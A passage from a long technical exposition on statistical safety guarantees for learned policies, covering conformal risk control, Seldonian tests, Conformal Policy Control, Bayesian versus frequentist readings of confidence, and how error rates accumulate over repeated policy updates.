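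In the blood sugar example, coverage is the probability that the range contains the next true value. It is a fixed number for a given calibration set, and over repeated calibration sets it follows a Beta distribution with parameters 901 and 100. The mean is 90.0% and the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points. About 48% of calibration sets lead to coverage below 90%, and one in twenty leads to coverage below 88.4%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also distinguishes between the mean of this distribution, which is all the guarantee controls, and the lower tail, which determines how often a bad calibration sample occurs.

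Experiments show a wider spread because researchers estimate coverage from a finite test set. With 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 1.3 points. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives a Beta-binomial distribution that combines the two sources of chance.

The general translation between the two forms is much looser. For costs between 0 and 1, a Seldonian guarantee with threshold d and error probability δ implies an average of at most

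d + δ(1 − d),

which is the combined bound for one episode from earlier. In the other direction, all we know is that the policy's expected cost J(a(D)) is never negative and averages at most α over data sets. By Markov's inequality, for any t above 1,

Pr_D( J(a(D)) > tα ) ≤ 1/t.

With α = 0.05 and t = 5, the expected cost could exceed 0.25 for up to 20% of data sets. An algorithm would nearly reach this limit if it returned a harmless policy for slightly more than 80% of data sets and a policy with an expected cost just above 0.25 for the rest.

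Getting a Seldonian guarantee from an averaged one therefore takes a lot of data. To ensure that J exceeds 0.01 for at most 5% of data sets, the user would need α = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The rule then needs 1,999 records even if none of them contains a loss, because the imaginary case alone contributes 1/(n + 1). The exact test from the running example needs 299.

For conformal prediction, a simpler way to restore δ is to use the Beta distribution directly. If the user allows at most 84 misses instead of 99, at least 95% of calibration sets lead to coverage of 90% or more. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same distribution to calculate how large a calibration set must be for a chosen confidence level. Two other methods give high-probability guarantees for more general losses. Risk-controlling prediction sets handle losses that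 never increase with λ. Learn Then Test handles any bounded loss by testing many settings and limiting the probability that even one unsafe setting passes, as the union bound did for the 27 insulin calculators.

### A cap on how far a new policy can go

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, uses the averaged guarantee to deploy new policies. The user starts with a trusted policy, whose expected loss is assumed to be at most α, and an untested optimised policy. For each action, the method takes the smaller of the optimised policy's probability and β times the trusted policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The result is the trusted policy when β is small and the optimised policy when β is large.

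In the rare-action example, the trusted policy takes a dangerous action with probability 0.001 and the optimised policy takes it with probability 0.1. With β = 10, the cap lowers the dangerous action's weight to 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 and leaves the safe action's weight at 0.9. After rescaling, the capped policy takes the dangerous action 1.1% of the time.

The program doesn't need to do the rescaling when it runs. It draws an action from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability

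min( 1, β × trusted probability / optimised probability ),

and otherwise draws again. In the example it keeps every safe action and one dangerous action in ten. This procedure, called rejection sampling, works even for language models, where the possible outputs are too numerous to list.

The method chooses β by raising it from a small value. At each value, it applies the capped policy's importance weights to the recorded costs. It adds an imaginary record with the worst possible cost and the largest possible weight, then divides the total weighted cost by the total weight. It stops before the result exceeds α.

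The imaginary record matters most when the data contain no harm. When 500 records included no dangerous action, the optimised policy passed the t-test on weighted costs outright. For the same records, with α = 0.05, the imaginary record limits β to about 24, and the capped policy's expected cost is 2.6%. The imaginary record has less effect when there are more real records. The table shows the method's results with 2,500 records, calculated with exact weights.

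| Dangerous actions in the records | Share of data sets | Cap β | Expected cost of the capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 100 or more (no effect) | 10% |
| 1 | 21% | 59 | 6.2% |
| 2 | 26% | 39 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 21% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 4 or more | 24% | 24 or less | 2.6% or less |

The average over all data sets is 4.4%, within the 5% limit. But 29% of data sets lead to a policy that exceeds the limit, and 8% lead to the full optimised policy, at twice the limit. In this example, a user whose records contain no dangerous action always gets the full optimised policy, even though the average is within the limit. The spread is much wider than in the blood sugar example because the result depends on a few heavily weighted records. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies this question for conformal prediction with reweighted calibration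 data, treating the error rate for a given calibration set as random.

### Why the proof needs stability

In conformal risk control, a larger λ can never increase the loss. Raising the cap β on a policy has no such property, since it might make the policy take fewer harmful actions at first and more later. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), by Angelopoulos, separates the original proof into two parts: a loss that never increases makes the algorithm stable, and stability limits the expected loss. An algorithm that is stable for some other reason can therefore have a guarantee even if its loss sometimes increases.

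Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected cost of the capped policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures instability. It is the expected relative change in β when one record in the data replaces another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 6.9%. The algorithm itself uses α as its target and doesn't subtract the extra term. Stability isn't automatic when harm is rare, because in the table a second dangerous record lowers the cap from 59 to 39. Most replacements, however, swap one safe record for another and change nothing.

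The theorem needs no assumption about how smoothly the cost depends on β, because the cap ensures that a 1% change in β changes no probability under the capped policy by more than about 1%. The theorem does require the exact weights. When the records come from several rounds of updates, computing these weights means summing over every order in which the data could have arrived, so in practice Prinster and colleagues treat the past policies as one mixture. They also estimate the largest weight from a sample, which could miss a rare action.

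A related theorem covers losses that can both rise and fall as λ increases, but it requires the algorithm to be stable. In a small example with three possible cases and four settings, an unstable algorithm always picks the setting that is worst for whichever case it hasn't seen, and its expected loss is 1.5 times the target α.

### Medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The first experiment tests this related theorem's method, which has no cap on a policy. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 medical questions. Another model split each answer into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each claim against a reference answer. The program deletes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. A stricter threshold can increase this loss. If an answer contains one true and one false claim and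 the false one has the higher score, deleting the true claim raises the loss from 50% to 100%.

Prinster and colleagues tried 20 values of α from 0.5% to 10% and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data, with 70% of the questions used for calibration. The average share of false claims was at or below α for every value. The method kept at least as many true claims as the two methods it was compared with, and often many more.

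One competitor was Learn Then Test, which deletes more to get its stronger guarantee. The other replaced each question's loss with its worst loss at any stricter threshold, so that ordinary conformal risk control applied. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with taking the worst value of the average loss, which always gives a lower curve. Correcting each question separately is more cautious because different questions have their worst losses at different thresholds.

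The result is good evidence that the average loss stays within α on this data set, as measured with labels from a language model. It is less informative about the theorem, which requires a loss that changes smoothly with the threshold, whereas this loss jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score. Averaging over 25 splits also hides how often a single calibration set led to a loss above α.

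In the second experiment, a program with the cap chose which records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arm movements (8,192 records), aircraft wing noise (1,503) and medical spending in the United States (33,005). It preferred the records it was most uncertain about, and the researchers labelled unusual records as more likely to break an artificial constraint. With α = 0.2, the violation rate stayed at the target while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap, possibly because the capped program avoided unhelpful records.

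Each run started with 48 records, only about ten of them for calibration. With ten calibration records and α = 0.2, the simplest form of conformal prediction has an error rate above 20% for 38% of calibration sets and above 30% for 15%. An average over many runs can look well controlled even when individual runs vary this much.

The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible, much as a cell can't produce some proteins. The researchers trained the model further over 20 rounds to prefer better sequences. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and with α above 0.6 the model found slightly better sequences than without it, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. A limit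 of 60% makes sense only because an infeasible sequence wastes a laboratory test without injuring anyone.

### Which guarantee suits which user

Prinster and colleagues write that neither type of guarantee dominates the other. In their comparison, Seldonian bounds are more conservative but protect against worst-case outcomes, while bounds on the average are tighter and permit occasional violations. But an averaged guarantee, unlike a Seldonian one, takes into account the size of a violation. Under an averaged guarantee with α = 0.01, at most 1% of data sets can lead to a policy that fails in every episode.

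A large population doesn't average out the luck of a data set that all the patients share, so they are only partly right to call the averaged guarantee the natural one for deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population. The averaged guarantee suits an organisation that calibrates many times, such as a laboratory that starts a new design project every week and cares about its total number of wasted tests. A hospital that calibrates an insulin calculator once for all its patients has more use for a guarantee with a separate δ.

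Prinster and colleagues consider the greatest difference to be that their method can make an unsafe policy usable by limiting how far it departs from the trusted one. The method therefore always returns a policy instead of No Solution Found. But the theorem assumes that the trusted policy's expected cost is at most α. If the old calculator exceeds that limit, the theorem doesn't apply.

A user can also combine the two by choosing a cap with one part of the data and running the Seldonian safety test on the capped policy with the rest. The test then needs fewer records because the cap limits the importance weights. In the rare-action example with β = 10, the largest weight falls from 100 to 11, and Hoeffding's bound requires about 72,000 records for a margin of 0.05 instead of about 6 million.

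## Confidence or belief: the frequentist and Bayesian readings

The guarantees described so far use the frequentist reading of probability, in which 95% is the share of data sets for which the method avoids a mistake. A patient whose new insulin calculator passed a safety test at 95% confidence will probably conclude that the calculator is 95% likely to be safe, but a frequentist guarantee doesn't support that conclusion. In the Bayesian reading, a probability is a degree of belief given the evidence, so it can apply to a single policy. This reading also requires a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate was before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the data at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

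### One clean record, four priors

In the running example, a policy is safe if it ends in catastrophe in at most 1% of episodes. If a policy completes 299 episodes without a catastrophe, the frequentist statement is that a policy with a failure rate above 1% would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

A uniform prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The posterior probability that the rate is above 1% is then 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the policy is safe with probability 95.1%. The frequentist figure is 0.99^299, so the prior has the same effect as one more clean episode. In this case, a patient who reads the confidence level as the probability that the policy is safe gets almost the right number.

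Now suppose the policy comes from a learning method that produces a failure rate of 1.1% in 99% of cases and a rate of 0.1% in the other 1%. Out of 10,000 such policies, 9,900 are unsafe, and about 363 of those get through 299 episodes without a failure. Of the 100 safe ones, about 74 do. So 83% of the policies that pass are unsafe, although the test wrongly approved only 3.7% of the unsafe ones and kept its promise. (This is the same calculation as the unsafe share of returned policies, with the prior in place of the mix of candidates.)

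| Prior | Chance that the policy is unsafe, before the test | After 299 clean episodes | Chance of catastrophe in the next episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all rates equally likely | 99% | 4.9% | 0.33% |
| Pessimistic: 99% on a rate of 1.1%, 1% on 0.1% | 99% | 83% | 0.93% |
| Even: 50% on each of those two rates | 50% | 4.7% | 0.15% |
| Optimistic: 1% on a rate of 1.1%, 99% on 0.1% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.10% |

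The uniform and pessimistic priors both assign a 99% chance that the policy is unsafe, but the same data lead to opposite conclusions. The uniform prior spreads that 99% over rates such as 20% or 60%, at which a clean record is practically impossible. The pessimistic prior places all of it at 1.1%, and 299 episodes aren't enough to distinguish that rate well from a safe one. Under the pessimistic prior, 750 clean episodes would be needed to bring the chance that the policy is unsafe below 5%.

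The last column averages over both the unknown failure rate and the random outcome of the next episode, which a Bayesian can do in one calculation. Under the pessimistic prior, the policy is probably unsafe, yet the chance of catastrophe in the next episode is 0.93%, slightly less than the user agreed to. The frequentist guarantee alone gives a higher figure, 5.95%, but it needs no prior.

### The argument against constraints on belief

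In the supplement to the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues reject two alternatives to the Seldonian definition. One would require the chosen policy to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, which they reject because a given policy either is safe or isn't.

A Bayesian agrees that the policy is either safe or unsafe, but still assigns a probability to its being safe. A patient either has an infection or doesn't, yet a doctor waiting for the laboratory result can sensibly put the chance at 30%. The objection that a fixed fact can't have a probability therefore works only for someone who already reserves probability for things that vary between repetitions.

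The other rejected definition replaces probability with belief. It lets the algorithm return any policy for which B(θ is safe | D) ≥ 1 − δ, where B is some measure of belief given the data. One of the two problems Thomas and colleagues raise is that the set of admissible policies depends on the data and is therefore random, whereas a designer's goals are not. This objection is weak, because the set of policies that would pass the Seldonian safety test also depends on the data.

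The more serious problem, they say, is that with N policies to choose from, the rule can return an unsafe one with probability up to min(1, Nδ). This happens for the same reason that, if 20 barely unsafe policies are each run for 299 episodes, at least one will often finish without a failure.

Whether this counts against Bayesian methods depends on what B is. The published supplement refers to two definitions of B "proposed above" that don't appear in it. They are in the 2017 version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, which suggests either the likelihood, Pr(D | θ is safe), or 1 − Pr(D | θ is unsafe). Neither definition uses a prior, so neither gives a posterior probability.

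For the clean record, 1 − Pr(D | θ is unsafe) is at least 95.05%. This is the frequentist confidence relabeled as belief, so the same objection applies. The likelihood is an even worse measure of belief. Any safe policy gets through one episode without a catastrophe with probability at least 99%, so the "belief" in safety would already be at least 99% after a single clean episode. But a policy that fails 40% of the time has a clean first episode 60% of the time, so the error rate under this definition can exceed δ even when there is only one policy to choose from.

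### Why a correct posterior needs no correction

Suppose B is a true posterior probability. Once the data are fixed, the returned policy a(D) is fixed as well. Every policy that the rule admits has a posterior probability of at most δ of being unsafe, and a(D) is one of them, however the algorithm picked it. Averaging over data sets gives

Pr( a(D) is unsafe ) = E_D[ Pr( a(D) is unsafe | D ) ] ≤ δ.

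The number of policies doesn't appear in the inequality. However, the probability on the left is taken over both the draw of an environment from the prior and the draw of data from that environment. For a particular environment, the error rate can be anything up to 100%.

Suppose the even prior applies to each of the 20 policies independently, so that a clean record makes a policy 95.3% likely to be safe. A team returns one of the policies with clean records, choosing on grounds unrelated to safety. Over many teams whose policies really are half safe and half unsafe, 4.7% of the returned policies are unsafe, and the same would be true with 2,000 policies per team. But if all 20 of one team's policies have a failure rate of 1.1%, that team returns an unsafe policy with probability 53%. Under the even prior, the chance that all 20 policies are unsafe is about one in a million, so such cases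 hardly affect the 4.7% average.

The objection therefore applies again whenever the prior is wrong, and the error can be easy to miss. The 20 policies probably come from one learning method and share its faults, so their safety isn't independent. Suppose the method produces either 20 safe policies or 20 unsafe ones, with equal probability. If 19 of the policies have had failures and one hasn't, all 20 are almost certainly unsafe and the last one was lucky. A team that assumed independence would ignore the other 19 records and still give the last policy a 95.3% probability of being safe. Searching over many policies makes such mistakes more dangerous, because it tends to select policies that the faulty prior overrates.

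The frequentist fix is to widen the bounds. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) covers the rule of choosing the policy with the highest lower bound on its reward, and shows that after a union bound, the margin contains the logarithm of the number of policies. For 20 policies, each would need 597 clean episodes instead of 299, but the guarantee would hold even if all 20 were unsafe.

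### Optimising a percentile of the posterior

Several methods for safe policy improvement start from a posterior, usually over the environment's transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each next state). They get this posterior by updating a prior with the recorded steps.

Delage and Mannor studied the percentile criterion in 2010. It looks for the policy θ with the highest guaranteed level y such that

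Pr_P( expected reward of θ in environment P ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is an environment drawn from the posterior. The inner average over episodes is the same as in the Seldonian guarantee. The outer probability is over environments that might have produced the one data set at hand, and no longer over data sets that one environment might have produced. Setting δ to 0.5 maximises the median expected reward, and setting it to 0 maximises the worst case.

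Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor showed that maximising a second-order approximation of the expected reward gives a policy close to the best one when there are enough observations.

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) describes δ as a bound on the probability that the policy fails to achieve a return of y when deployed. This return is an average over episodes, so the fraction of single episodes that fall below y can be far larger than δ.

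Robust methods approximate the percentile criterion with an ambiguity set, a set of environments that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm returns the policy with the best result in the worst environment of the set. If the set contains the true environment, that result is a lower bound on the policy's expected reward. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) builds both frequentist and Bayesian sets. The frequentist set comes from a concentration inequality like the one behind SPIBB, with the same large factor of 2^S for S states. The Bayesian set is the smallest region around the average posterior environment that holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability.

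They then argue that even the Bayesian set is larger than necessary, because it gives a valid bound for every policy at once. Given the data, the returned policy is fixed, so the bound only has to hold for that policy. This is the Bayesian reply to the supplement, used here to reduce the data needed. Their algorithm, RSVF, starts from a guess at how valuable each state is and builds a set just large enough for that guess. It then finds the best policy for the set, adds that policy's values to its list of guesses, and repeats until the bound holds for the policy it found. The loop may never finish, in which case the algorithm can fall back on the larger Bayesian sets.

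Behzadian and colleagues improved the sets by changing their shape. In their small example, one action leads to one of three states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the bad state is rare. At 80% confidence, an ordinary round set guarantees an expected reward of −0.06, while a set that is narrow in the direction of the bad state guarantees 0.16. The exact 20th percentile of the expected reward under the posterior is about 0.15, so the reshaped set's bound is nearly tight, though the published 0.16 is slightly too high. Their method accepts any posterior, so the guarantee can be no better than the prior.

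### How often Bayesian methods are wrong

A Bayesian method also has a frequentist error rate, which researchers can measure by fixing an environment and drawing many data sets from it. Petrik and Russell did this with 200 simulated data sets of each size. In their simplest test, one action leads to five possible states, and each method computes a 95% lower bound on the average value of the next state. RSVF's bound was too high for 5% of data sets, the intended rate, while the bounds from the frequentist sets and the larger Bayesian sets were never too high.

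Ten failures in 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 9%. The more important limitation is that the test drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the algorithm used. Under those conditions, a Bayesian bound has the right error rate on average by construction, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when the prior is wrong.

On two complete decision problems, a simulated swimmer in a river and a model of a growing animal population, none of the robust methods, including RSVF, ever violated its bound. Petrik and Russell conclude that RSVF is still too cautious there, partly because it splits δ among all the state-action pairs and partly because it lets the worst case vary independently for each pair.

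The error rate of the clean-episode test can be calculated without simulation. With the uniform prior, belief in safety reaches 95% after 298 clean episodes, one fewer than the frequentist test requires, and a policy with a failure rate just above 1% completes 298 clean episodes 5.004% of the time. The optimistic prior is much less reliable. With it, the policy would be approved before the first episode, and would still be approved after 299 episodes with one failure. A policy that fails 1.1% of the time has at most one failure in 299 episodes with probability 16%, about three times the permitted 5%.

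Stopping rules also affect the error rate. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) tests a learned policy by updating a posterior over the probability that it meets its specification, and stops when the confidence reaches a given level. A Bayesian has no problem with this, because the posterior depends only on the observed data and not on the tester's plans. But suppose a tester with the uniform prior keeps running a policy until belief in its safety reaches 95%, however long that takes. A policy slightly less safe than the threshold requires is then almost certain to be approved eventually, because at some point its record will look safe enough by chance. The bounds from betting prevent this, but they require more data than a test with a fixed number of episodes.

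With enough data, the two readings usually converge. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches the frequentist's bell curve given mild conditions, including that the prior doesn't rule out the truth. The theorem doesn't help with 299 episodes and no failures, where the likelihood is far from a bell curve and the prior can move the answer from 0.05% to 83%.

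*Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) includes a term for prior misspecification in its frequentist bound. This term becomes large when the prior is narrow. The Bayesian bound has no such term because it assumes the prior is correct.

### Theorems with the wrong label

Published guarantees often mix the two readings. Laroche and colleagues introduce SPIBB with the percentile criterion and write that importance sampling gives frequentist bounds while SPIBB gives Bayesian ones. But the error bound in their theorem comes from a 2003 inequality by Weissman and colleagues, which uses no prior and limits the share of misleading data sets in any fixed environment. The SPIBB theorem is therefore a frequentist guarantee, and their experiment tests it as one by drawing 100,000 data sets from a single grid.

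The 1 − δ in Wienhöft and colleagues' beta version is a degree of belief, but they state the theorem's guarantee of safe improvement as holding "with high probability 1 − δ", the same wording as in the bound that uses no prior. This matters little in practice, because a uniform prior barely affects the interval at the millions of records per state-action pair that these theorems require.

### Designers, regulators and owners

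The designer of a general-purpose algorithm doesn't know which problems its users will have, so there is no sensible prior to build in. The natural choice is a guarantee that holds for every source of data. The designer can still use prior knowledge to choose the candidate policy, which is then tested for safety on held-out data. A bad prior leads to worse candidates and more answers of No Solution Found, but it can't push the error rate above δ.

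A regulator has to judge claims from applicants who want approval. If applicants could choose their own priors, many would choose optimistic ones, and unsafe policies would pass at three times the permitted rate or more. A fixed frequentist test limits that rate whatever the applicants believe. Once the regulator has followed up enough earlier approvals to know how often such policies turn out to be unsafe, it can do better by using a prior based on that evidence, which nobody can adjust to suit an application.

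The owner of one policy is asking a Bayesian question, which the frequentist guarantee alone can't settle. An owner without a trustworthy prior can instead work out which priors would justify the conclusion. With 299 clean episodes and the two failure rates in the table, the policy is at least 95% likely to be safe if its prior probability of being unsafe was no more than about 52%. An owner who got the policy from a method with a good record can probably accept that prior. If the method usually produces policies slightly over the threshold, the owner needs more episodes.

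## Many updates in a row

An owner who installs one policy relies on one safety test, but many systems update their policies repeatedly. A company may retrain its advertising policy every week on the latest records, and each new version goes through its own test, with its own chance δ of error.

### How the errors add up

Suppose a team runs a Seldonian algorithm every week with δ = 0.05 and the same threshold d, and tests each candidate on fresh data. After K weeks, the team might want to know any of three quantities, which can differ widely: the chance that at least one of its policies was unsafe, the expected number of unsafe policies, or the chance that the current policy is unsafe.

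By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the K policies was unsafe is at most Kδ. Fresh test data give a tighter limit, because each test then has at most a δ chance of error whatever happened in earlier weeks. The team therefore gets through K weeks without an error with probability at least (1 − δ)^K. With δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one unsafe policy is at most 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, for 20 updates, and 93% for a year of 52. The true chance equals these limits if every test has exactly a 5% chance of error.

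The expected number of unsafe policies is also at most Kδ, which is 1 for 20 updates and 2.6 for 52. If the algorithm returns a new policy every week, each unsafe policy stays in use for one week, so on average the team spends at most 5% of its weeks with one. An online shop that risks a few lost sales may accept this without a correction. A hospital that wants to avoid installing even one unsafe policy has to consider the probability of at least one, which can reach 64% over 20 updates.

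If this week's run was certain to return a new policy, the chance that the policy now in use is unsafe is at most 5%. But when a run returns No Solution Found, an older policy stays in use, and that policy may be unsafe. In the earlier example with 1,000 teams, a run returned an unsafe policy 4.5% of the time and a safe one 3% of the time. If one team repeats such a run every week, starting from a safe baseline, each policy it installs stays in use for about 13 weeks on average. After 20 weeks, the policy in use is unsafe with probability 47%. In the long run, this probability rises to 60%, the share of returned policies that are unsafe.

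Cohen and colleagues guarantee safety with probability at least 1 − δ per iteration, so the chance of an unsafe policy adds up across iterations in the same way. Their method, diverse exploration, installs several different policies in each iteration. Records from one policy give precise estimates only for similar policies, so candidates that resemble the old policy are more likely to pass a safety test based on those records, which slows improvement. Cohen and colleagues prove that when the next candidates are unknown, dividing the episodes equally among the available safe policies is the best choice in the worst case. They report fast improvement and safe performance on three test problems. But installing more policies can also lead to more errors. If each iteration installed ten policies, each with its own test at δ = 0.05, up to half of the iterations could include an unsafe one.

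### Retrying and reusing data

Errors also accumulate when a team installs only one policy. Suppose a team tests a new candidate on fresh data every week and stops at the first one that passes. If every candidate is barely unsafe and δ = 0.05, one passes after 20 weeks on average, and the policy the team installs is certain to be unsafe. K must therefore be the number of tests, including the failed ones.

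The same thing happens when a team retests one candidate as more episodes come in. With d = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a policy passes the exact test after 299 episodes without a catastrophe, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. If the policy's true failure rate is just above 1%, the chance of wrongly approving it is at most 5% under any one of these rules, but 9.3% for a tester who tries all three in turn.

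Jagerman and colleagues' search-engine algorithm repeats its test after every query, using a growing set of records and the same δ each time. They present their theorem as a bound on the error for the whole run, but its 2δ applies to a single round. With their δ of 5%, that is 10% per round, so the union bound reaches 100% after ten rounds. The real error rate is probably much lower, because consecutive tests use almost the same records and their bounds are cautious, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

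A team may also test every new candidate on the same set of safety data. The harm depends on what the team learns from each test. If it sees only whether a candidate passed, and stops at the first pass, it reaches a fifth candidate only after four rejections, so that candidate is fixed in advance. There are then only K possible candidates, and the union bound of Kδ still holds. If the team continues after a pass, its next candidate can depend on which earlier ones passed. Twenty tests then allow about a million possible candidates, and covering them all under Hoeffding's bound takes 5.6 times as much data as a single test. If the team also sees each candidate's measured cost, it can fit the next one to chance features of those records, and a simple count of candidates no longer bounds the error.

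### A budget for all the errors

The remedy for repeated tests is to fix one δ for the whole series and give each test a share of it. A common schedule gives test number k

δ_k = 6δ / (π²k²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than δ, however many updates there are. By the union bound, the chance that any test ever approves an unsafe policy is at most δ. The expected number of unsafe policies approved is also at most δ, as is the chance that the current policy is unsafe.

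Later tests get smaller shares of δ, so they need more data. The table compares them with a single test at δ = 0.05, which needs 299 clean episodes when d is 1%.

| Test number | Share δ_k | Data under Hoeffding's bound, compared with a single test | Clean episodes needed for d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.2 times | 348 |
| 20 | 0.0076% | 3.2 times | 944 |
| 52 (one year of weekly tests) | 0.0011% | 3.8 times | 1,134 |
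| 520 (ten years) | 0.000011% | 5.3 times | 1,593 |

The number of episodes needed per test grows slowly. The first year takes about 49,000 clean episodes in total, compared with about 15,500 if the team makes no correction. A team that knows it will stop after 52 tests can instead give each test δ/52, which takes about 36,000. Under the t-test, which is least reliable at such small shares of δ, the 20th test needs 5.3 times as much data as a single test.

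The schedule assumes that each test uses fresh data, which is the harder condition to meet for a system that changes very often. A program that modified itself every hour would reach its 8,760th test within a year. That test needs 2,155 clean episodes, only about seven times the usual 299, but the program would have to collect that many new ones every hour.

Testing less often is another way to save data. If an algorithm tests after every round, the millionth test needs about ten times as much data as a single test. If it tests only when the number of records doubles, it runs 21 tests in roughly the first million rounds, and the last one needs 3.2 times as much as a single test.

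### Looking at the data as they arrive

Repeated tests of one candidate on a growing dataset share most of their records, so the union bound overstates their combined error. Medical statisticians use this fact in group-sequential designs, where researchers plan a limited number of interim analyses and apply a stricter limit at each one.

Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve and a team tests a barely unsafe policy at five equally spaced points. At δ = 0.05 each time, the policy has about a 13% chance of passing at least once. Pocock's 1977 design lowers the limit at each point to about 1.7%, which brings the overall chance back to 5%. The last analysis then needs 66% more data than a single test to reach the same margin, but a clearly safe candidate will often pass much earlier. A design by O'Brien and Fleming uses a very strict limit at the start and one close to the full 5% at the end,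 so the last analysis needs only about 13% more data than a single test. A team that doesn't want to commit to exact dates can use an alpha-spending function, a rule fixed in advance that sets how much of δ the team may use by the time a given share of the data has arrived.

These designs still need a planned end. A confidence sequence doesn't. It is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, one after each episode, with

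Pr_D( J(θ) ≤ U_m for every m ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary bound satisfies this only for an m chosen in advance, while the bounds from betting satisfy it for every m at once. Testing one policy with the doubling schedule builds a crude confidence sequence, with a new bound at each doubling.

A confidence sequence stays valid however often the user looks at the data, but it covers only one policy. A team that tests many policies needs a separate sequence for each and has to divide δ among them. Confidence sequences can't solve the problem for Jagerman and colleagues, because their algorithm changes the new policy after every query.

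### One bound for every policy

Vignola and colleagues avoid dividing δ among policies by putting the bound on the environment instead. Their algorithm learns how a system, such as a car, responds to its controls. With probability at least 1 − δ, a confidence band around the learned responses contains the true ones in all episodes simultaneously. If it does, any policy that is safe under every response in the band is safe in reality, however many policies the algorithm tries. SPIBB's bound on its model's errors covers all allowed policies for the same reason, but only for one data set.

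Nobody can check every possible response, so the algorithm draws a finite number of random models before it starts. With enough draws, at least one is close to the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. After each episode, the algorithm trims all the models to fit inside the latest band. It then chooses a policy whose expected cost is below d by a set margin in every model. The margin makes up for the remaining gap between the closest model and the truth. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost of at most d. The 2δ adds the δ allowed for an incorrect band to the δ allowed for the case where no draw is close.

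The number of draws needed is roughly ln(1/δ) divided by the chance that a single draw is close enough. For a system with four state variables and a moderately accurate starting model (an error bound of 2 in the theorem's units), that chance is below 1 in 3,000, so δ = 0.05 requires at least 8,900 draws. Vignola and colleagues call their bound conservative and find that far fewer draws are enough in practice, but the theorem does not apply with so few.

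The theorem also assumes that the user knows how far the starting model can be from the truth, and that at least one policy is safe under every response within that distance. If the user sets this distance too small, the guarantee can fail in all the episodes at once. The episodes share a single chance of failure, whereas each test in a series of separate tests has its own small chance.

The policies stayed within the limit throughout training on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both. Vignola and colleagues ran each task only five times, which is too few to confirm the error probability. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, starting from recorded drives. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed safe in three runs. For the car,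 they replaced the random models with a group of neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses a confidence sequence for each place on a map. In its example, a rover on Mars doesn't know which terrain is safe. The rover measures the places it visits, and enters a new one only if the lower bound on that place's safety is high enough and there is a safe way back. With probability at least 1 − δ, every step is safe. This is a stronger guarantee than safety on average, but it requires predictable results from the rover's moves and a known limit on how much safety can differ between neighbouring places.

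Requiring the bound to hold at every time step makes it only a little wider. On a map with 400 places and δ = 0.05, the statistical part of the bound widens by about 11% after 100 nearby measurements and 21% after 10,000. In tests that included real Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe places as an older method and never entered an unsafe place.

### When the reference moves

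A fixed threshold d sets the same standard at every update. If d is based on the baseline, each returned policy may become the next baseline, which changes d. Cohen and colleagues let the user compare each policy with either the initial policy or the previous one.

That choice matters a great deal when there is a tolerance. If each policy only has to match the last one within ζ, the tolerance in SPIBB's theorem, K updates can lower performance by up to Kζ. With a tolerance of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, 20 updates could lower the average reward from 0.8 to 0.4. A smaller δ doesn't prevent this, because the loss can happen even if every test is correct. Without a tolerance, the reference can get worse only when a test wrongly accepts a worse policy, but later policies are then compared with that one.

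Statisticians who compare new drugs with existing ones call this gradual loss bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that detects a disease. They tracked sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rose. They called an approval bad if the new version was unacceptable compared with any version approved before it.

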